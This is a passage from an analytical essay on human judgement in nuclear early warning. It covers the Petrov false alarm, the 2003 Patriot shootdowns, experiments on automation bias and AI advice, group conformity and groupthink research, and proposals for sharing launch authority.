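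Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that the satellite had probably seen sunlight reflected off high clouds. Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and was watching the missile fields of Montana at a shallow angle. Soviet engineers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards it. As different clouds began to reflect, the system counted more launches. Forden and colleagues present this as a guess, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the following year to assign another satellite to view the same fields from a different direction.

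Petrov did not know about the reflections, but he knew that the system was immature. The Soviet Union had brought it into service only that year, and he later said that its builders had rushed it. According to the Sun Journal, which printed an interview with him in 2004, he was a military engineer who had worked on the satellite system and written the emergency protocol. This experience probably made him better placed than most duty officers to doubt the system.

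Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert, most often the number of missiles. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) explains that his training had led him to expect an all-out assault, so five missiles seemed far too few. The number was good evidence that night, but checking it would not catch every false alarm. In November 1979, test data on NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, enough to look like an all-out assault.

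The lack of confirmation from radar was a weaker reason to doubt the alert. Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, according to Forden and colleagues. Even in a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. The accounts suggest that Petrov decided within minutes, when a blank radar screen was little evidence of a false alarm.

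He also told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong and clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that one could in those conditions. This reason is hard to assess, since a real attack should also pass the checks. He described his decision more simply to the American journalist David Hoffman, as "a funny feeling in my gut" (reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*).

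Petrov was never certain of his decision. In an Associated Press interview, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put his confidence that night at even odds, and he told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He also remembered sitting frozen for a few seconds, staring at the red screen and unable to reach for the telephone, until a sense of duty took over.

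All of this comes from interviews that Petrov gave long after the event, and the reasons he stressed changed between interviews. He left no full record from the night itself because he did not fill in the logbook during the alarm, for which his superiors reprimanded him. He may have thought of some of these reasons only later.

### What Petrov told his superiors

Petrov almost certainly did report the alarm to his superiors, and the important point is that he reported it as false. The BBC article describes him ringing the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction, and the Los Angeles Times and the Sun Journal also describe him telling his superiors that the alarm was false. In the popular version, which appears in WGBH's account and in the opening of the same BBC article, he kept the alarm to himself.

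Petrov's superiors may already have known about the alarm. He remembered the General Staff calling him for more information, so Forden and colleagues think the system may have forwarded the warnings to them automatically. If so, he could not have stopped the alert from going up the chain and could only tell his superiors how much to believe it.

Sources also disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have launched if he had confirmed the attack. The BBC calls retaliation almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on how Russia controls its nuclear weapons, supports Dvorkin. According to the chapter, the Soviet leader could order a launch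 only after a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radar to confirm what the satellites had detected. A satellite alarm alone could still activate the leaders' emergency communications and lead them to issue a preliminary command that connected the launch network.

On the other side, Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which he called an accident-prone policy. Both positions can be right if the warning had to come from satellites and radars together. Petrov's confirmation would then probably not have caused a launch, because there were no missiles for the radars to find. It could still have put nuclear forces on higher alert during a very tense month. The case for a safe outcome also rests on little evidence, because, according to the chapter, almost no information is available about the command system.

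If five missiles had really been on their way, the reasoning that led Petrov to dismiss the alert would have made him miss the attack, and historians would cite him as a case of algorithm aversion. So his decision doesn't prove that people should overrule machines, though it is often held up as proof. The safeguard was radar, which would have exposed either a false confirmation or a false dismissal, though the latter with only about 15 minutes left.

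### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which use radar to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British and an American aircraft in two accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation relied on automatic settings by default.

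On 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to a 2004 summary by Britain's Ministry of Defence, the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

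The ministry found that the computer's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The battery was also without its full communications equipment, which made it harder for the crew to see the wider air traffic.

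On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would fire by itself once they were. On his account, nobody meant to approve a launch, whereas the Tornado's crew died because people approved a wrong classification.

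The automatic mode was there because a crew may have only seconds to react to a short-range ballistic missile. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed at least eight. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had set the system up for heavy missile attacks and had trained operators to trust its software. Instead, most of what flew past was friendly. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

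John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the accidents for the Army and summarized his findings in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argues that automation had changed the crew's job from controlling the system to supervising it, but the Army kept training them in fixed drills. To overrule a classification in under a minute, an operator must know how the system makes mistakes, and drills that always end in a correct engagement do not teach that. Petrov was in a much better position because he knew his system's weaknesses and had several minutes. Hawley also doubts that putting a person in charge of the machine is enough, because people are poor at monitoring a system that hardly ever fails.

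Later research supports the emphasis on training. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained two groups of engineering students to use a diagnostic aid. One group experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only warned that errors were possible. The first group later checked more of the underlying data, but some students in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis.

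### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people's knowledge of artificial intelligence affects their willingness to take its advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to decide.

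In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, others that the testing and training were still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Overall, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who had AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices are averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and the well informed use better judgement. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

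The curve fits that interpretation but does not prove it, because whether switching is wise depends on the advice. There is also little data at the expert end, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, and guessing would have produced 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a reasonable response to being bad at recognising aircraft. Consistent with this, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

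### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The analysis of errors covered only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

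Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, roughly double the raw rates.

The difference comes from the denominator. The first pair divides the errors by all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct and this error was impossible. The regression counts only trials with wrong advice. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, halving the first pair's denominators gives nearly the same result as the regression.

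| Errors divided by | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 = 3.9% | 143 of 1,592 = 9.0% |
| Half of those trials | 20 of 258 = 7.8% | 143 of 796 = 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second pair of percentages is more useful because it measures how often people accept a wrong answer when the machine gives them one. About one cadet in 12 did so, with a margin of error from 4% to 12%, as did more than one civilian in six.

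The figures on rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, it would count a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer as averse to algorithms. Correct advice should have come up in about 258 trials. If all 229 "rejections" were real, cadets ignored correct advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe when they got 77% of practice rounds right. The similar rates for cadets (44.4%) and civilians (45.1%) are therefore poor evidence that the two groups distrust machines equally.

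Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians barely responded to the description. Asking how well a machine has been tested is a good habit for a warning officer, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

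Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, made the cadets more careful. The study cannot establish this. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets volunteered. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task had not changed. However, people's experience of AI advice had changed in that time. The cadets were also better at the task, although the regression adjusts for practice scores. One of the three researchers works at West Point, whose training they praise.

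Cadets received a small course credit for completing the survey, but nothing else depended on their answers. The experiment also could not measure omissions, such as failing to notice an attack that a machine had not flagged, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### From aircraft pictures to missile alerts

The aircraft test resembles a Patriot crew's job more than a missile-warning crew's. The test and the Patriot job both involve classifying one object in a short time, and real air-defence operators can learn what friendly aircraft look like. A missile-warning crew has about three minutes, can ring other sites, and has never seen the attack it is supposed to recognise.

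The experiment also differs from missile warning in the order of events. In the experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. People who have just made up their minds tend to stick to their view, which would reduce automation bias and increase aversion. In missile warning, the machine raises the alert first, so the crew starts from the machine's conclusion. The 8.3% rate could therefore be too low for a warning crew, even one made up of the same cadets.

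Other differences could raise or lower the error rate. Participants saw both friendly and enemy aircraft, while nearly all missile alerts are false, so a warning crew has more reason to be sceptical. But an officer who wrongly dismisses an alert could be responsible for leaving the country undefended, which may make the officer more likely to pass it on. The BBC article describes doing so as the safe course for someone in Petrov's position. The survey doesn't show which pressure is stronger. Its firmest lesson for missile warning is only that groups of people can differ considerably in how readily they accept wrong advice.

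### When an AI system explains the alert

Armed forces already use AI systems to sort information for commanders. Kahn and colleagues cite a news report that American forces used one, the Maven Smart System, extensively to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. A similar system in a warning centre could read the sensor data, briefly summarise the alert and explain why it looked like an attack or a fault. This could save time when the crew has only minutes, and could show them when two sensors conflict.

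The summary could also hide such a conflict. A crew that reads "satellite and radar data indicate an attack" may not learn that one radar was down or that both reports came through the same computer. Anything the summary leaves out could lead the crew to make an error of omission unless it checks the original data.

An explanation also adds less evidence than it seems to. It should raise the odds of an attack only if the system is more likely to produce it for a real attack than for a false alert. Suppose the system writes a convincing account for 98% of real attacks and 95% of false alerts. Reading the account should then multiply the odds by only 98/95, or about 1.03. Confirmation by the second sensor in the earlier example multiplied them by 95, yet a fluent paragraph may feel more convincing than a mark on a radar screen.

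Experiments suggest that people do give such explanations too much weight. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

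Sources probably helped because people could check them. This agrees with a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs get people to think critically about a system's output and check it for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

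Some evidence also supports making people think before they rely on a machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a commander who chose a system by asking its users might choose one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

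None of these experiments involved a warning crew or a threat to anyone's life. The delays they imposed would also take up time that a crew needs in a three-minute assessment, so a workable version would have to be quick. Before the AI summary appeared, each crew member could record which sensors had reported the attack, which should have reported it but had not, and whether the ones that had not were working. Writing "radar: nothing yet, too early to expect it" takes a few seconds, and Petrov would have seen from such a note how little the empty radar screen meant.

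## Conferring with others without merely agreeing

Once a crew has judged an alert, officers at several command posts compare their views in a warning conference. Several people should catch a mistake that one person would make, but only if they formed their views separately.

### How copying cancels the benefit of a group

Suppose three reviewers examine a false alert, and each has a 10% chance of believing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all three believe it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that half the time the second and third reviewers simply repeat what the first one said. The chance that all three believe the false alert becomes

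0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

which is about 50 times higher. The next table compares some ways of bringing it down.

| Reviewers | All of them believe the false alert |
|---|---|
| Three who copy half the time | 5.05% |
| Four who copy half the time | 5.005% |
| Three with a 5% error rate who copy half the time | 2.5% |
| Three with a 10% error rate who copy one time in ten | 1.1% |

A fourth reviewer hardly helps. Reviewers with half the error rate help more, but less than reviewers who seldom copy.

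These figures assume that one doubter is enough to stop an alert. If each reviewer also has a 10% chance of dismissing a real attack, at least one of three independent reviewers will dismiss it, and so stop the alert, 27% of the time. If two votes out of three decide, the group makes each kind of error 2.8% of the time. The voting rule sets the group's criterion, and independent judgement raises its sensitivity. The public accounts of the 1979 and 1980 conferences mention no vote.

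### Asch's lines

People copy each other even when the right answer is obvious. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which one student sat among six to eight others who were secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The wrong lines differed from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. In those rounds, the 123 students tested answered wrongly 36.8% of the time.

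So they still gave the right answer in nearly two-thirds of these rounds. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 76% conformed to the group at least once, and more than four in ten did so at least four times.

Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some had decided that they must be wrong. Others suspected that the rest were blindly following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, so an officer who sincerely denies being swayed may still have been. Some of those who held out had come to think the majority was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. A commander could make it an explicit duty for officers to report what they see, even when they think the majority is right.

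Subjects were wrong 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities raised the error rate little further. The American system has four main command posts, so the last post to speak could face a majority of three.

One ally greatly weakened the pressure. When another person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when one person disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further off than the majority's. But if an ally who had answered correctly for six rounds then joined the majority, subjects conformed about as often as those who had never had an ally.

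The basic result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average was 25%. Most of these subjects were students among strangers, with no training in the task. Officers would probably have more confidence in their own judgement, but they would have to contradict members of their own profession. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, subjects conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

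### When the task is hard and important

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that people were less likely to copy others when a lot depended on the answer, but only if the task was easy. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016), students looked at a photograph of one person and then tried to pick that person out of a line-up of four. Two people working for the experimenters answered first, and in 26 trials both gave the same wrong answer.

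Some students saw the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten, while others saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second. The experimenters told some students that the test measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate could win $20, and told others that it was only a pilot study.

When the task was easy, making it important roughly halved conformity, to about 15% of trials. When it was hard, making it important raised conformity from about a third of trials to about half. The usual explanation is that people conform for two reasons. They may want to avoid standing out, which matters less to them when accuracy counts. They may also believe that others know better, which matters more when they are unsure and badly want to be right, as they would be when judging a missile alert.

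The evidence for this reversal is fairly limited. The first experiment had only 90 participants, about 22 per condition, although importance also increased conformity on hard tasks in a second experiment. Later studies of payment had mixed results. In an online experiment with 391 people, participants chose the most popular answer to trivia questions more often when they were paid for correct answers. When Franzen and Mader paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, errors fell from 33% to 25%, which they thought cast doubt on the earlier findings. But their subjects were judging lines, which is much easier than recognising a face after half a second, and Baron and colleagues had also found that rewards reduced conformity on easy tasks.

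Deferring to others can also be sensible. Suppose an attack and a false alarm seem equally likely at first, and each officer's reading is right 90% of the time. Two officers report an attack, but the third reads the data as a false alarm. If the first two judged independently, the odds of an attack are (9 × 9) / 9, or 9 to 1, and the third should defer. If the second merely repeated the first, the odds are 9 / 9, or even. The third officer can't tell which happened if the second only says "we agree". A report such as "our own satellite feed shows four launches" would be much more informative.

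### Rank

Officers on a warning conference hold different ranks and are trained to obey, whereas Asch's majority had no authority over the subject. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Torrance gave reasoning problems to three-man American bomber crews. Crews usually adopted the right answer when the pilot had it, but were more likely to ignore it when it came from the gunner, who had the lowest status. The difference was smaller in crews that Torrance had put together for the experiment. Rank might therefore do less harm in a conference among strangers than in a crew that has served together for months, though the strangers would still know each other's ranks.

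Airline accidents provide more evidence. In 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain said it was, nobody questioned him further, and the collision killed 583 people. Dumas attributes the captain's mistake to six years spent mostly in simulators, where pilots never had to wait for clearance. His crew may have deferred to his rank, since he was also the airline's head of flight training.

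In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the cases, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. Captains may take more of the difficult flights, but this pattern would also appear if first officers found it hard to correct them.

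Airlines responded to such accidents with training called crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as a way to make pilots draw on their colleagues' opinions and abilities. It teaches captains to ask for objections and junior pilots to state theirs plainly. The training changes how crews behave in simulators, but airline accidents are so rare that its effect on the accident rate is hard to measure.

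Disagreement from others can also make it easier to resist authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 men followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. When two other participants, who were actors, refused to continue, only four of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

Something similar may have happened in October 1962, when American destroyers dropped small practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface near Cuba. About 40 years later, Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said that the exhausted captain had ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, had helped to talk him out of it. Arkhipov was the captain's equal in rank, which probably made it easier to object. Other veterans doubted that the captain had come close to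 firing.

### Two pilots and one computer

A second person may also be no help in catching a computer's errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely to overlook a problem the computer had not flagged and to follow a computer instruction that other instruments contradicted.

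In the 1999 experiment described earlier, students working alone with a computer aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it did not flag. If two such students checked independently and either could raise the alarm, they would both miss only about 17%. The crews did no better than individuals, so the second person added almost no independent checking. Perhaps both looked at the computer first, or each assumed the other was watching the instruments.

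Those crews were students, but in 2001 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that airline pilots also did no better in pairs than alone. Crews even shared the false memory from the earlier engine-fire experiment, in which pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. A warning officer who asks a colleague "you saw that too?" may therefore get a sincere yes about something that was not on the screen.

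Training has had mixed results. Teaching people about automation bias made the student crews and individuals less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the computer had missed. It had no measurable effect on the pilots in 2001. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who ran the engine-fire experiment, found that making pilots formally accountable did not change their performance either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

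### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the best-known theory of bad group decisions in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He asked how intelligent advisers could have approved plans as poor as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He concluded that members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop examining what they are agreeing to, which he called groupthink.

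Janis thought cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, was the main condition for groupthink. In his view, it was more likely if the group was cut off from outsiders, its members had similar backgrounds, it had no orderly method for weighing options, and its leader made a preference known early. It was also more likely under stress, when the group saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

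He listed eight symptoms. The members think they cannot fail and do not question their own morality. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as evil or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, so everyone seems to agree, and they put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader.

He therefore recommends that the leader hold back at first and ask every member to look for faults. Separate subgroups should work on the same problem, and outside experts should question the plan. One member should act as devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the group favours. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to air remaining doubts.

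Janis drew the theory from famous failures, so those cases cannot also test it. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam using records released since Janis wrote. He found that the presidents had worried more about political damage at home, and had been less swayed by their advisers, than Janis believed. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared several historical decisions by having raters sort statements about how each group had behaved. They found that faulty leadership and procedures went together with the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

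Laboratory experiments support this. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave student teams a school-management problem and trained their leaders to be either open or directive. Directive leaders stated their own preference first and did not encourage other ideas. Their teams proposed fewer solutions and brought up fewer of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers, though it should have if cohesion were the main cause.

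Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) studied 19 international crises involving the United States. They used historical accounts to score each decision for seven defects, such as failing to consider alternatives or to plan for setbacks, and had outside experts rate the outcomes. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes. The correlations were about 0.6, but with only 19 crises, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.8.

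The result is better evidence for the value of careful decision-making than for groupthink, because the researchers counted defects in the decision, which could also come from haste, overwork or a single stubborn leader. Historians also tend to look harder for mistakes when they know a crisis ended badly. In 1989 David Welch argued that newer evidence on the Cuban missile crisis showed more defects than the study had recorded, even though the outcome was good. Herek and colleagues replied that Welch had made major errors.

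Janis's theory of groupthink makes the practical claim that a leader who announces a preference early gets less information from the group, and this has held up fairly well. The evidence that cohesion is the main cause of groupthink is weak, and researchers have rarely found all the symptoms together.

### A call among people who may not know each other

Janis wrote about advisers who met repeatedly over weeks or months. A threat assessment conference may be over in minutes, and the officers on the call may never have met. The table compares the conditions he described with those of such a call.

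| Janis's condition | On a short warning conference |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Often weak, though officers share a profession and sometimes a crew |
| Isolation from outsiders | Strong, because the call is secret and urgent |
| Similar backgrounds | Likely among officers |
| No orderly method | Unlikely, because officers follow checklists |
| Leader states a preference early | Possible whenever a senior officer speaks first |
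| High stress and little hope of a better option | Likely if the alert looks real |

Some of the conditions for groupthink are present, but the officers on the call have had no time to develop shared illusions or appoint mindguards. Asch's experiments are a better guide, because his subjects conformed within minutes among strangers. Groupthink is more likely among the people who decide the procedures, and which options the president will see, long beforehand. If they have spent years convincing themselves that their sensors can't fail, they could pass that belief on to the officers.

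### Whether groups are less hawkish

A group might still protect a country by restraining a leader who is too ready to use force. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues published large experiments on groups that tested three "hawkish biases", habits of thought that tend to favour conflict. People may think less of a peace proposal because an opponent made it, assume that an opponent caused harm on purpose, or gamble to avoid a sure loss.

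Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Whether one leader decided or all members had an equal say made little difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea.

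The second bias matters most for an alert, because officers who expect hostility may read an ambiguous signal as deliberate. The experiments show that discussion alone is unlikely to remove a bias that most members of a group share, but they didn't test trained officers or a missile alert. The participants also had no equivalent of a second sensor, which a group handling an alert may be able to check.

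It may therefore matter more who is on the call than how many. Kertzer (2022) presented data on 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and he and his colleagues argued that the advisers' own hawkishness affected what the country did. Haste may matter too, since Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) report in *Shooting From the Hip* that intuitive thinking is associated with support for deterrence, and careful thought with support for diplomacy. Supporting deterrence, which relies on threats, is not the same as supporting a launch, but the finding suggests that a hurried group would lose some of its caution.

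### Keeping judgements separate

The best-tested remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's experiment but had some subjects write down their answers before hearing the others. These subjects conformed much less. Writing on a pad that they then wiped clean had a weaker effect than writing on paper they had to sign. Asch found separately that people also conformed much less if they heard the majority's answers but gave their own in writing.

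Committing to a judgement can also make people stubborn. An officer who has signed "high confidence" may be slow to change that rating when the radars detect nothing, so each post should record the time of its judgement and expect to revise it. Warning crews already use a short scale of confidence, so each post could enter its level within seconds on a console that reveals all the answers at once.

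If officers have to speak in turn, it makes sense for the most junior to go first. This removes the pressure to agree with a superior who has already spoken, but there is little direct evidence on how much it helps. Junior officers may know what the commander thinks anyway, and later speakers can still copy the first.

None of this helps if every officer sees the same faulty data, as happened in November 1979. Separate displays fed directly by different sensors deal with that problem, as long as the officers at each post say which source they are using.

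Dumas, like Janis, recommends assigning someone to criticise the group's view. Experiments suggest that this helps less than real disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. People may discount objections from someone who was assigned to object. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that devil's advocates slightly reduced groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their first choice, and that real dissent reduced it more.

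In Asch's experiments, even a dissenter with a worse answer than the majority's made people less likely to follow the majority. But his subjects thought the dissenter was sincere, so the result may not apply to someone who has been told to disagree. Commanders cannot order sincere dissent, but they can avoid punishing it and ask for it before they give their own view.

| Remedy | Time it takes during the call | What can defeat it |
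|---|---|---|
| Record answers, then reveal them together | Seconds | Every post has the same bad data |
| Juniors speak first | None, because only the order changes | Juniors already know the senior view |
| Separate sensor feeds | Seconds to name the source | A fault or natural event that affects both sensors |
| Devil's advocate | About half a minute for one prepared question | People treat the question as a formality |
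| Sincere dissent | Unpredictable | Fear of a superior, or nobody has doubts |
| Janis's outside experts and second meeting | Too long | The deadline |

The prepared question could be "What would our screens show if this were a computer fault?" It gives people a reason to look for contrary evidence even if nobody has doubts yet. The first four remedies could fit into a three-minute assessment if crews had practised them, but nobody has published a test of them in a warning conference.

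### Who must agree to a launch

In the United States, officers confer about the alert, but the president alone can order a launch. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Wellerstein (2019) compared this with arrangements elsewhere, which outsiders know only in part. In France, the president and a senior military officer on the president's staff each hold half of the codes. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and at least two of them apparently have to approve. Outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of the two. China seems to require approval from the heads of two committees, but one person headed both when Wellerstein wrote, so no second person had to approve.

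Supporters of sole authority point to the deadline for a decision. They also argue that requiring two people to approve would weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knew about the rule could prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Finally, they argue that sole authority protects civilian control, since Cold War presidents several times resisted generals who were more willing to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein accepts that history but notes that two civilians would preserve civilian control just as well as one.

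The case for sharing authority is that any single person can be impulsive, ill or badly advised. Armed forces already apply a two-person rule almost everywhere else they handle nuclear weapons. The American system has an informal check, because officers might refuse an obviously unreasonable order, but nobody has defined when they should. Wellerstein thinks relying on one person is dangerous, and asks why those who trust this informal veto do not want to make it official.

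Wellerstein also sees a trade-off in group size. A small group may work better but be more prone to groupthink, while members of a large group may leave the responsibility to each other. Legislators do not always restrain a president, since individual members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

Several proposals would do little about a false alert. In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed that the president should need Congress's approval to use nuclear weapons unless others had used them first. A president who believed a false alert would think the exception applied. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the Attorney General confirm that an order was lawful, but a lawyer could honestly approve a response to an attack that had not happened.

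Under a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the president would need the agreement of the next two officials in the line of succession, usually the Vice President and the House Speaker, to order a nuclear attack. If nobody could reach them in reasonable time, the president could decide alone. This would be a strong check on a president who suddenly ordered an attack when there was no alert. During an alert, however, the check might often lapse because the president would have only about six minutes to decide.

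Even if all three were on the call, they would probably hear the same one-minute briefing, and an error in it could mislead all of them. They would add more protection if each heard directly from a different command post and answered before learning what the president thought. That would take time, and it could prevent a justified response if the attack is real. If each of the three independently has a 90% chance of being reachable and approving a justified response, all three will do so only about 73% of the time.

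How much that drawback matters depends on whether the country has to launch before the warheads land. Blair proposed giving up launch on warning and relying on forces that can survive an attack. Wellerstein calls this perhaps the most radical solution, but it is also the one that would give several people time to examine the evidence separately before they had to agree.

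## The leader's decision to launch or wait

If the officers on the call believe an alert, the president has to choose between launching before the warheads land and waiting to see whether they do. As far as the public record shows, no American president has faced that choice. Researchers have learned about it mostly from retired officials, simulations and surveys, along with a false alarm that reached the president of Russia in 1995.

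### What the president would see and hear

Former officials have described the equipment used for a launch decision better than the conversation in which the president would make it. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase that holds the strike options. Bill Gulley, a former head of the White House Military Office, wrote in 1980 that the options filled a book of about 75 pages. Robert Patterson, a military aide to Bill Clinton, later compared the list to a restaurant menu. Strategic Command also has officers called nuclear strike advisers. Daniel Post, who used to run their training, has since co-written two of the psychological studies discussed below.

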